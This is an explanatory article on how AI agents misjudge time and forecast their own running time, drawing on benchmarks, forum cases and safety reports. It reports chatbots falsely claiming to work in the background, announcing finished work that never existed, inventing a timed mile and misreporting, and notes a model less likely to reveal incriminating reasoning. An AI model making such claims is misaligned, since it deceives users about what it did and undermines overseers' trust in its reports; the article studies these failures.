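# How Language Model Agents Misjudge Elapsed Time and Task Durations

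## What a language model can know about time while it works

A language model is a program that continues text. An agent is such a model working on a task. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues until it treats the job as finished. Using *AgentTime*, a set of 222 test tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that leading agents mostly overestimate how long they will take, and that some stop well before the time a user asked them to work is up. Chatbots built on similar models also promise to report back later even though no process is running that could do so. This section describes what information about time reaches a model, which helps explain these errors.

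Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the context, which consists of the instructions, the messages, any tool results, and what the model has written so far. The research group Epoch AI gives the maximum context length as 1 million tokens for Claude models and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

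In an ordinary chat, the user sends a message and the model writes one reply, called a turn. The model does not run between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless", so the chat software has to resend earlier messages for the model to take them into account. The model can therefore receive the same text whether the user answers after five seconds or after a long weekend, unless something in the text indicates the time.

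An agent's run lasts longer because a piece of software around the model keeps calling it. This software is the harness. It gives the model tools, carries out the actions the model asks for, puts the results into the context and calls the model again. Claude Code is the harness and Claude the model inside it, as Anthropic puts it; OpenAI's counterpart is Codex. To fix a failing test, Claude might run the test suite, read the error, search for the source file, edit it and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes chains of dozens of such actions on a single instruction. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and details from early in the run can drop out. (A note of when the work began could easily be one of them.)

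### What fixes the running time

Wall-clock time is physical time as an outside clock measures it. Each step of a run has a wait before the first token, then a stretch of writing, then whatever time a tool takes. The writing lasts as long as the number of tokens divided by the number of tokens per second. For a run whose steps follow one another, then:

running time = sum over all steps of (wait + tokens written ÷ tokens per second + tool time)

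The wait for a model's first token includes queueing, routing and processing the prompt, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *Time to first token*. Longer prompts generally lengthen the wait, and a busy server can increase queueing time even when the model's computation is unchanged.

Writing speed varies just as widely. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens of code, roughly 700 characters. This takes 4 seconds (50 tokens per second) on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Through a provider's API, which lets other software use a hosted model, it takes 8 seconds including network delay (25 tokens per second). On a consumer graphics card, with the model compressed to use fewer bits per number, it takes 20 seconds (10 tokens per second).

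Providers now sell speed separately from the model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than usual, at up to 750 tokens per second. At that rate the 200 tokens would take about a quarter of a second to write. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times its usual output rate, but does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Load also affects speed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a steadier speed than standard service, "even during peak demand". Speed therefore depends on the deployment, so the model's name isn't enough to determine it, and the prompt doesn't reveal it either. As Garikaparthi points out, the model can't see the hardware, the network or the other factors that set its speed while it writes.

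To forecast its running time, an agent would need to foresee how many tokens it will write, as well as know its own speed. The blog post *Your agents are not time aware*, an earlier account of the AgentTime project, reports on *ProgramBench*, a test in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. The agents spent more than 80% of the wall-clock time thinking and writing rather than waiting for tools. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code ran for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 in Codex for 17.5, although the two models write at similar speeds, 62 and 81 tokens per second. The difference in speed would account for a factor of about 1.3, but the actual gap was nearly fivefold, which the post attributes to the harness and the effort.

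### What the model has to go on

Every model has plenty of information about only one kind of time, how long things take people, because its training text is full of people reporting it. The provider usually supplies the current date too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the date through the API in August 2025. He had not supplied it, but the model answered correctly. It also gave the right date in French when he added an instruction to speak French. OpenAI was evidently supplying the date in hidden instructions that his own did not replace.

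Agents get much more information about time. Claude Code and Codex both give the model tools that can read a clock, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko supplied a clock for test questions that allowed no other tools. They also found time cues, meaning anything from which a reader could infer elapsed time, in every log they examined. For example, a test run prints "Finished in 2.34s", and a file listing shows when a file was saved, such as "Jun 25 21:41". An agent that sees one listing early in its run and another late can in principle work out the time between them. A model's own remark that a step should take about ten minutes also stays in the context, but it is a weaker cue because it is only a guess.

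Garikaparthi separates the information a model has (how long tasks take humans, a current timestamp) from the information it lacks (its own speed, the time it has spent generating). The table below extends that division to agents.

| Information | In a chat reply | In an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| How long people take over a task | Yes, from training text | Yes, from training text |
| Today's date | Often, from the provider | Often, and tools can show it |
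| The time of day | Only if the software supplies it | Yes, if the agent reads a clock |
| How long a tool took | Rarely relevant | Often, in the tool's output |
| Its own tokens per second | No | Not directly |
| Time since it began | No | Only by comparing clock readings or timestamps |

Knowing the date, reading a clock and judging a duration are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The date doesn't change during most runs, so it doesn't help an agent tell ten seconds from ten minutes. A clock gives the current time, which the agent can turn into a duration only by subtracting an earlier reading. An agent that first checks the clock halfway through a run can't use it to measure the first half. Judging a duration means estimating it without a clock, as people do when they leave a meeting and guess that it lasted about an hour. Such guesses are often wrong, but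 rarely by a factor of ten.

### Measuring the miss

The usual measure of error in such guesses is the deviation factor, the larger of estimate divided by actual and actual divided by estimate. A perfect estimate scores 1. In one of Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8, a deviation factor of about 5. An estimate of 8 seconds for a 42-second task would score the same, because the factor measures the size of an error but not its direction. The ratio of estimate to actual shows the direction, since it is above 1 when the estimate is too high.

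Ofengenden and Andriushchenko average deviation factors with the geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root, so factors of 2 and 8 average to 4. Using deviation factors keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. If an agent guesses four times too high on one task and four times too low on the next, the geometric mean of its ratios of estimated to actual time is 1, which looks like perfect calibration, but its average deviation factor is 4.

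METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons" that measure how difficult a task an agent can do. Because they are given in minutes and hours, readers often mistake them for the length of time an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes therefore means that METR expected it to succeed on about half of the software tasks that take a human expert that long.

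GPT-5's time horizon does not measure how long GPT-5 itself would take, or whether an agent knows even roughly how long it has been running. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation of the errors is imitation, meaning that models repeat the durations people write down for human work. Given METR's remark about speed, this would produce large overestimates. For example, an agent that finishes two hours of human work in 20 minutes, but forecasts two hours, has a deviation factor of 6. The imitation explanation predicts that an agent's estimates will follow human durations from task to task, and that they will be too high by roughly the factor by which the agent outpaces a person. It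 also predicts that forecasts will not change when a provider moves the same model onto faster hardware. The explanation fits Garikaparthi's account of the training data, in which there is plenty about how long tasks take people but nothing that ties the difficulty of a task to the model's own running time.

According to the missing-clock explanation, models misjudge time because nothing in their context gives it, so supplying a clock should eliminate the errors. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* by having models negotiate under a time limit. GPT-5.1 closed 4% of deals when it knew only the overall limit and 32% when it also received the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was counted in turns instead of seconds, the same models closed at least 95%. The clock helped a great deal, but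 most deals still failed, possibly because a model that cannot tell how many seconds its next message will take has difficulty using a count of seconds remaining.

The no-sense explanation holds that models have no stable internal measure of duration to which a clock reading could correspond. A person locked in a room without a watch can still tell an hour from a day, but on this explanation a model cannot. Garikaparthi puts it most strongly, writing of "zero temporal proprioception", after the sense by which people feel the position of their own limbs. If so, once the time cues are removed, a model's reports of how long it worked will bear no relation to the actual time. This is hard to test because a long transcript usually means a long run. A model that simply goes by the amount of text in its context will therefore report longer times for longer runs, even if it has no sense of duration.

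These explanations are compatible. A model with no clock or sense of duration must still produce a number when a user asks for one, and the human durations in its training text are the obvious source. The explanations also account for different errors. A clock can correct an agent that misreports the last half hour, but it cannot show how long a future job will take, so even a perfect clock might not improve forecasts. Reading a clock correctly is also no evidence that an agent has a sense of time.

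## Chatbots that promise to report back or keep a timer

The simplest errors about time happen in ordinary chat. A user asks the model to do a long task, and it replies that it will get started and report back. That reply ends the turn, and nothing runs between turns, so the work never starts.

In January 2026 an editor at the technology site TechRadar gave ChatGPT nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries on Britain's first registered black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and asked for a spreadsheet. As he recounts in his article *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, ChatGPT recommended building it carefully in stages and promised that its next message would contain a download link. But ChatGPT couldn't send another message until he wrote to it again. An hour later he asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT said two to three hours. The next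 day there was still no spreadsheet.

His question about the time had started the model running again. It used that turn to write an estimate and a remark about column layout, when it could have transcribed a page. (He eventually got his data one page at a time, in separate files that he uploaded to Google Sheets himself.) When he complained, ChatGPT correctly explained that it could not go on working once a turn had ended. It also said that his question had "paused the build", but nothing was being built. It withdrew its claim that the first stage was in progress only after several more failed attempts.

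GPT-5 did the same in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the bug report *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, Phillip_Loacker describes the problem in a version of Cursor built on 8 August 2025. On bigger tasks, GPT-5 would write that it had started and would let him know when it was done, and then the thread ended. He couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, but longer tasks sometimes triggered it, as did asking the model to get back to him. This is stranger than the ChatGPT case, because Cursor is a harness and could have kept calling the model until the work was done. A harness usually treats a message that requests no tool as the sign that the agent has finished, so GPT-5's promise to report back may have ended the job.

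The longest example is an undated GPT-4o transcript that a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*. The user wanted new branding on a picture of a food kiosk. GPT-4o wrote that this typically took "a few hours to a day", then spent about a day promising a first version shortly or within an hour or two. When asked what time its clock showed, it replied that it had no built-in clock and, in the same sentence, promised an update within two hours. When the user wrote that the design must be ready by now, GPT-4o replied that it was. It eventually wrote that it could not edit or upload images.

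A clock would not have prevented GPT-4o's promises in this conversation, because no process was doing the promised work and, by GPT-4o's own final account, it lacked the tools to do so. The lack of a clock therefore explains little about promises to report back, though it may explain other errors.

### The rule in ChatGPT's prompt

OpenAI gives ChatGPT's models hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before a user's first message. Two prompts that users extracted, *GPT-5 Thinking* (dated 23 August 2025) and *GPT-5.2 Thinking* (dated 1 March 2026), contain almost the same rule. It describes the model as "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background to deliver later" and forbids it to tell users to wait or to estimate how long its future work will take. Because the wording comes from users, it may be incomplete.

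The GPT-5.2 extract also has instructions for a model that is running out of time or tokens. The model should hand over whatever it has and be honest about what is missing, because a partial result is "MUCH better" than a promise of later work. It should not ask a clarifying question either, since a question also ends the turn with the work undone. GPT-4o made false promises in the kiosk conversation, and when the user finally ordered it to make the design, it asked for a logo, a colour scheme and a photo of the rotisserie, which the user had already sent.

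Outsiders can't easily judge how well the rule works. The TechRadar case falls between the dates of the two extracts, so the rule was probably in force in ChatGPT's thinking models at the time, and it forbids estimates like "2–3 hours". But TechRadar does not name the model, and a different ChatGPT model may have had different instructions. The rule also covers only ChatGPT. GPT-5 in Cursor gets its instructions from Cursor, which would have needed to add a rule of its own.

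Banning estimates is a blunt remedy in any case. It stops the model from quoting a false delivery time without making it any better at judging a true one. (Anthropic's Claude Code has a rule against time estimates too.)

### How often models claim background work

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives a deception rate of 1.6% in real ChatGPT traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. A reply counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This includes false claims of background work, as well as invented citations, misreported tool results and answers more confident than the model's own reasoning. The card gives no separate rate for false claims of background work.

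*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, includes a category for a model telling the user that it is working in the background when it is not. GPT-5.2 did so in 16.0 of every 100,000 turns (about one in 6,000) and GPT-5.4 in 8.3 (about one in 12,000). GPT-5.2's rate is a hundredth of its overall deception rate, though the two figures come from different samples and procedures.

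To get these rates, the researchers took random ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They had GPT-5 Thinking read a reply from each, along with the reasoning behind it, and label any misbehaviour. They also tried to forecast GPT-5.4's rate with a method that OpenAI piloted in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The method removes the last reply from real conversations with GPT-5.2 and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. The forecast of 12.1 per 100,000 turns was too high, but it correctly predicted a fall.

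The fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The two rates are based on only about 30 flagged replies in about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and about 60 in about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models.

The sample leaves out the kinds of conversations in which several of these promises occurred, which may be partly why even the higher rate seems negligible next to the forum complaints. It excludes chats with file attachments, so it would have missed TechRadar's nine photos. It also excludes traffic from outside products such as Cursor, and every model except the thinking versions of the GPT-5 series. Most turns in ChatGPT also give the model no occasion to promise anything. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many turns ask for a job long enough to invite a promise,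 but if one in fifty does, and all the false claims occur in those turns, GPT-5.4's rate there would be about 0.4%, or one in 240.

False claims of finished work are far more common than false claims of continuing work. In about 256 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.2 claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it had not, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 259. GPT-4o's announcement of a "finalized kiosk design" that never appeared would count as such a claim. The rate of these claims did not fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the rate for claims of continuing work roughly halved.

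There is less detail on later models. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no separate rate for background work. It reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour in coding could easily fall without any change in how often the model makes idle promises in chat.

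### Timing a run by voice

ChatGPT's voice mode has made similar false claims about keeping time. A TikTok user known as Husk asked it to time him running a mile. It made up a time and then insisted that it had kept track. In April 2026 the interviewer Laurie Segall showed a video of the exchange to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, Altman called it "a known issue", said the voice model could not start a timer, and guessed that it would take "maybe another year" before this worked well.

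Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which replied that it had the ability, though some voice models might not. He asked it to time another mile and said almost immediately that he had finished. ChatGPT gave his time as 7 minutes 42 seconds.

By Altman's account the model had no timer, so the missing-clock explanation does fit here. But it doesn't explain why the model answered 7 minutes 42 seconds, or why it sounded confident, since a person without a stopwatch would normally mention not having one. The imitation explanation would predict a figure like this because it is a respectable time for an amateur runner, even though the man had been gone for only a few seconds.

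Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* dates the model behind that voice mode to the GPT-4o era, so it was well behind the text models of the time. OpenAI replaced it on 8 July 2026. The older system waited for the user to stop speaking before it replied. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new one listens and speaks at once and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or use a tool. OpenAI credits this design with "a better sense of time". That is plausible, because a model that takes in sound at a steady rate receives input even while the user is silent. But OpenAI offers no measurement of the improvement, and keeping the rhythm of a conversation is a different task from timing a mile.

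It is unclear whether ChatGPT voice can keep a timer as of December 2026. The July announcement doesn't mention one, and neither does the October entry for the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which lists more natural accents and more varied phrases for telling the user that a search is under way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk tried the July model straight away, but he asked it how many times the letter E occurs in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. The year Altman gave runs until April 2027.

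### When the promise is true

A chatbot can honestly promise to report back if some program will keep running after the turn ends or start again later. That program also needs the tools for the job and a way to get the result to the user. Products now meet these requirements in several ways.

For a scheduled task, the software stores an instruction and a time, then sends the instruction to the model as a new request at that time. The model does nothing in between, but a promise such as "I'll send you the figures at nine tomorrow" can still come true.

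In a background run, the model keeps working while the user does something else. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes such a mode for developers, with a window of two or eight hours to complete a request. A chatbot on this service could reasonably tell a user to expect an answer within eight hours, because the figure would come from the service and not from the model's own estimate.

Some harnesses also give the agent a tool for setting its own alarm. The agent might start a long test, set the alarm for half an hour later and end its turn. The harness then calls it again to read the result. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", which it describes as always-on agents, to the GPT-6 Astra card. Getting back to someone later may be routine for such an agent.

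The table below shows how the truth of one sentence, "I'll get back to you when it's done", depends on the product.

| Where the model writes it | What happens after the reply | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in the case TechRadar describes | Nothing, until the user writes again | No |
| Cursor, in the bug report by Phillip_Loacker | The thread ends | No |
| ChatGPT voice since July 2026, after handing a question to a stronger model | The stronger model works while the conversation goes on | Yes, within the conversation |
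| An app using OpenAI's background mode | The request keeps running | Yes, if the app passes the result on |
| A chat that can schedule tasks | The software calls the model at the set time | Yes, if the model really set the task |

The same model could write the sentence in several of these rows, and whether it is true depends on which product the model is running in. Training can't supply that information, because developers keep building new products around the model afterward, so it has to be in the context. ChatGPT's flat rule that the model cannot work in the background is weak for the same reason. It is correct for an ordinary chat but would be false in the last three rows.

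OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 gives developers sample instructions that tell the model to avoid ending its turn while it can still take an authorised next step. It also warns against stopping after an offer to do the work. OpenAI wrote these samples to address behaviour it had seen in the GPT-6.2 models, which may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The work still stops too early when this happens, but the user knows that it has stopped.

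### Lies, imitations or wrong beliefs

OpenAI classes false claims of background work as deception, and one angry user on its forum calls ChatGPT a fraud. Whether the claims are lies depends on what goes on in the model when it writes them. If the model registers that no work will follow and writes the opposite anyway, it is fair to call the claim a lie. The model may instead wrongly treat background work as something it can do in the product. Or it may promise to be in touch because a colleague or hired designer would say so at that point in the conversation, without registering whether it can do the work at all.

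OpenAI's published rates don't distinguish between these possibilities. Williams and colleagues count a fact as "fabricated" only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue, but their definition of claiming background work has no such condition, so it covers both honest mistakes and lies. Since the monitoring model sees the reasoning, OpenAI could sort the flagged replies by whether the model had noted that it would not be working. That breakdown would be more useful here than another overall rate. It may become harder to produce, since the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes that model as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

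These confessions are weaker evidence than they seem of what the model registered the day before. A model answering a complaint has the earlier messages in its context but no memory of a day's idleness, so it writes an explanation that fits the transcript. ChatGPT's "That was my mistake" to the TechRadar editor reads like an admission that it had known better, but it was produced this way. So was its account of the paused build, which was invented.

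Some evidence suggests that models make these promises because they have wrong beliefs about what they can do. Phillip_Loacker guessed that GPT-5 was trying to use a feature that existed only in ChatGPT. In Andrew's forum thread, *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, another user found that reminding GPT-4o that it couldn't get back to them helped to stop the promises. Correcting a model that has a fact wrong should have that effect, but a reminder also works as an instruction, so it would discourage a model that was only imitating too. Husk's experiment is evidence against wrong beliefs, since ChatGPT went on claiming to have a timer after hearing the head of OpenAI state the relevant fact. Phillip_Loacker also noticed that DeepSeek, a model from a different company, often did the same in Cursor. A mistaken belief about ChatGPT's features explains that less naturally, although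 DeepSeek could have picked up the habit from ChatGPT transcripts in its training text.

Imitation explains more of the details. "A few hours to a day" is a plausible turnaround for a human designer, and 7 minutes 42 seconds is a plausible time for a mile. GPT-4o apologised for having underestimated the work, as a late contractor might, and it also agreed when the user assumed the design was ready. Each promise also stays in the context, which makes another promise more likely. Training may strengthen the habit. One user in Andrew's thread suspected that a promise "counts as a completion". This could happen if people or models grade single replies during training, since a confident plan may score well when the grader never has to wait for the result.

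Imitation therefore seems to be the best explanation for the content of these promises and the times they include. Wrong beliefs may well contribute, particularly when a model has no information about its product. Lying is currently the least supported explanation, mainly because it requires evidence from the model's reasoning, which the published reports do not provide.

Two fairly easy experiments would help explain why chatbots make these promises. The first is to ask the same model, in a fresh chat, whether it can go on working after its reply ends. If it answers yes, its information about the product is wrong. If it answers no but still promises to report back when another user gives it a long job, ignorance alone can't explain the mistake, and the next step would be to read its reasoning before the promise. The second experiment would compare jobs that need equally long replies but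 that people handle differently, such as a logo that a designer takes away for two days and a long story that a parent makes up on the spot. If the model is imitating people, it should promise to come back with the logo but tell the story immediately.

Giving the model a working scheduler might be the most informative experiment. If its promises reflect a plan to return and its only mistake is about whether it can, it should start using the scheduler. It may keep promising without using the scheduler if it is only imitating how a human colleague talks.

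## How far agents' forecasts of their own running time miss

In a paper published in March 2026, Garikaparthi asked four models to forecast their own running time on tasks that mostly take them seconds. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported asking stronger agents to do the same for jobs that can run for hours. Most of the forecasts were too high, and the size of the error depended on the model, the tasks and probably the machine.

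### Forecasts for a single reply

Garikaparthi's 68 tasks range from printing "hello world" to writing a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. They also include summaries, haikus and logic puzzles. Garikaparthi first described each task to the model and asked, "How long will it take you to complete this?" The model then did the task, and Garikaparthi measured the time from the request to the end of the reply.

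| Model | Median of forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Garikaparthi sums this up as an overshoot of four to seven times, but that is true only of the two OpenAI models. Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, small open models that Garikaparthi ran on an A100 processor, usually guessed too low. Their guesses also had almost no relation to the actual times. (A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasts rise with the times in a straight line, and 0 that no such relation exists.)

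OLMo3-7B's ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 1.8 on easy tasks to 0.39 on very hard ones. Forecasting half a minute for every task would produce the same pattern, because that is too high for a 10-second task and too low for an 80-second one. The open models' medians are therefore closer to 1, but this does not make them better forecasters. A slower machine also lowers the ratio even if the forecast stays the same, so GPT-5 would look well calibrated on slow enough hardware.

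The wording of the question may have pushed the guesses up. The models were asked for just a number and a unit, with "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples. Many of the tasks took the OpenAI models less than ten seconds, so copying the shorter example would have produced a guess more than three times too high. Running the test again with "3 seconds" as the example would show how much the examples affect the guesses.

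Garikaparthi also varied how much GPT-5 reasons before it replies. Its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest setting to 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this drop to the extra reasoning making the runs longer, and so closer to guesses that were already too long.

The result for Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret. Turning on thinking mode lowered the median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59, which Garikaparthi takes as a sign that the forecasts leave out thinking time. But thinking mode produced three to five times as much text and took proportionally longer. If the forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.2. The forecasts must therefore have grown roughly two to four times, so they included part of the extra time.

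In a last test, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 about one of its errors, for example that it had forecast 120 seconds for a task that took 28.8. Its average overestimate was 13.2 times on five tasks before this feedback and 2.3 times on five different tasks afterwards. Individual forecasts were still two to four times off, and the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets of tasks were small and different. Still, this is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it suggests that the model errs partly because it doesn't know how fast it runs, and that a single measurement can partly correct this.

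### Choosing the longer of two tasks

A model could be wrong about the scale of its running times and still correctly pick the longer of two tasks. Garikaparthi tested this by describing two tasks and asking the model which would take it longer. With random pairs the models were almost always right, but one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then picked 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of these, the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise labelled "easy", took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labelled "trivial", took 20.3 seconds.

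GPT-5 chose correctly on 2 of these 11 misleading pairs. Random guessing would do that badly or worse about 3.3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges by how hard a task looks and has no knowledge of its own speed to correct that judgment. GPT-4o chose correctly on 6 pairs and the two open models on 5 each, about what guessing would give.

Eleven pairs are too few to support a strong conclusion. The 0.033 probability counts only unusually low scores, and it doubles if equally extreme high scores count too. Four models took the test, and if all four were guessing at random, the chance that at least one would get 2 or fewer right is about 12%. In five of the pairs, the two running times are within about 12% of each other. In one of those five, the task labeled faster has the slightly longer listed time (3.85 seconds against 3.72), and the "correct" answer comes from a majority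 vote over six runs.

In the other six pairs, one task took between 1.4 and 4.3 times as long as the other. Since GPT-5 got only two pairs right overall, it got at least four of these six wrong. That makes Garikaparthi's reading of GPT-5 plausible, but GPT-4o's score is not evidence of the same habit. Most people would also have got the FizzBuzz pair wrong. Judging by difficulty is sensible when no better method is available, and the near-perfect scores on random pairs show that a method like this usually works.

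### Six jobs with tools

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer jobs in a simple harness with a command line, Python and a text editor. The forecasts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published ratios by the actual times.

| Job | GPT-5 forecast | GPT-5 took | GPT-4o forecast | GPT-4o took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 6 min | 53 s | 1.5 min | 8 s |
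| Debug a project | 7 min | 44 s | 3 min | 12 s |
| Analyse data | 4 min | 41 s | 4 min | 10.3 min |
| Build a command-line tool | 10 min | 75 s | 8 min | 10.3 min |
| Refactor old code | 8 min | 67 s | 5 min | 10.2 min |
| Write a test suite | 25 min | 57 s | 20 min | 10.2 min |

Garikaparthi describes these forecasts as 5 to 10 times off. That is true of five of GPT-5's six forecasts and none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o succeeded on only a third of the jobs, and its last four runs all lasted just over ten minutes and differed by no more than seven seconds, so a time limit probably stopped them. Its forecasts for those four were within a factor of 2.5, closer than nearly all the others in the table, but only because the runs continued until something stopped them.

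The two models' forecasts for those four jobs are very similar, although GPT-4o's runs lasted 8 to 15 times as long. The forecast seems to depend on the job and hardly at all on which model will do it. Four jobs are too few to establish that, but the same pattern appears with stronger agents.

### The AgentTime forecasts

AgentTime draws its 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Fifty-two of the tasks are exam questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions across academic fields). The others include repairing software, editing slides, operating a desktop computer, reproducing a research result and training a small language model. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort.

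Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, without access to the forecast, the same agent did the task while a timer ran outside its sandbox. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and did not ask the agents to work for a particular length of time, so the timer measured each agent's natural runtime, which is how long it takes when it alone decides when it is done.

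| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Average of forecast ÷ runtime (geometric mean) | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical deviation factor | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Fable 5.1's typical forecast misses by a factor of 2.6, but its errors go in both directions, so the medians are close, at 15 minutes against 13. Sol errs more consistently in one direction. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing every Sol forecast by 3 would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. Most of the difference between the agents would then come from Sol's consistent bias. No single correction factor would remove the error that remained.

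Some of that scatter is unavoidable, because an agent's running time varies between runs of the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. On average, a model used about twice as many tokens in its highest-usage run of a problem as in its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. If running time varies about as much as token use, a forecast of the agent's typical time for each task would still miss a single run by a factor of about 1.3. The forecasts in AgentTime miss by much more.

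A few answers were strange. Astra forecast 80 hours for one task, and Fable gave no number for six tasks and answered zero minutes for two. Forecasting seems to be separate from keeping to a schedule, since Astra misses by a factor of only 1.18 when a user tells it how long to work.

The size of the overestimate should be quoted with the set of tasks it was measured on. *Your agents are not time aware* describes an earlier version of the suite, on which Sol overestimated its running time sevenfold and Fable 5 threefold. On the later version, the same Sol model overestimated about threefold. The earlier suite had more exam questions, 78 out of 235 tasks, and according to the post, agents overestimated short tasks the most. The change in tasks may therefore explain part of the drop, but the difference in the number of exam questions seems too small to explain all of it.

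### How the forecast grows with the task

An average error doesn't show whether an agent can tell a short job from a long one. For that, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the runtimes:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(natural runtime) + error

They call the slope β the compression exponent. When a task takes ten times as long, the fitted forecast is 10^β times as high. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes for a job that takes it 10 minutes. With an exponent of 0.24, its forecast for a 100-minute job would be only 1.7 times as high, or 26 minutes. With an exponent of 0.89, it would be 7.8 times as high, or 116 minutes. With an exponent of 0, the agent would forecast 15 minutes for every job.

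On the full suite, all three agents lengthen their forecasts roughly in proportion to the work. The exponent is 0.89 for Sol (95% interval 0.78 to 1.01), 0.89 for Fable 5.1 (0.78 to 0.99) and 1.12 for Astra (0.97 to 1.29). Forecasts with an exponent of 1 can still be inaccurate, because an agent that always forecasts three times the true running time has an exponent of exactly 1. Sol comes fairly close to doing that.

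The earlier study on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test, had very different results. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had to print a forecast in minutes as the first line of the run. The exponents were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, and both agents in effect guessed around an hour and a half for every run. Opus 4.8's runs lasted from 10 minutes to nearly three hours, an almost eighteenfold range, over which an exponent of 0.24 only doubles the forecast.

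That guess happened to be close to how long Opus 4.8's runs took. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs 17.5, and only 1% of its forecasts were that accurate. But Opus 4.8 was no better at forecasting, since on its runs of under 25 minutes it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

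### Why the flat guess disappeared

The exponent rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9 within a few model generations, possibly because newer models are better at forecasting their own running time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko treat the two studies separately because both the models and the tasks changed. They don't report an exponent for the older agents on the full suite, so the improvement could have another cause.

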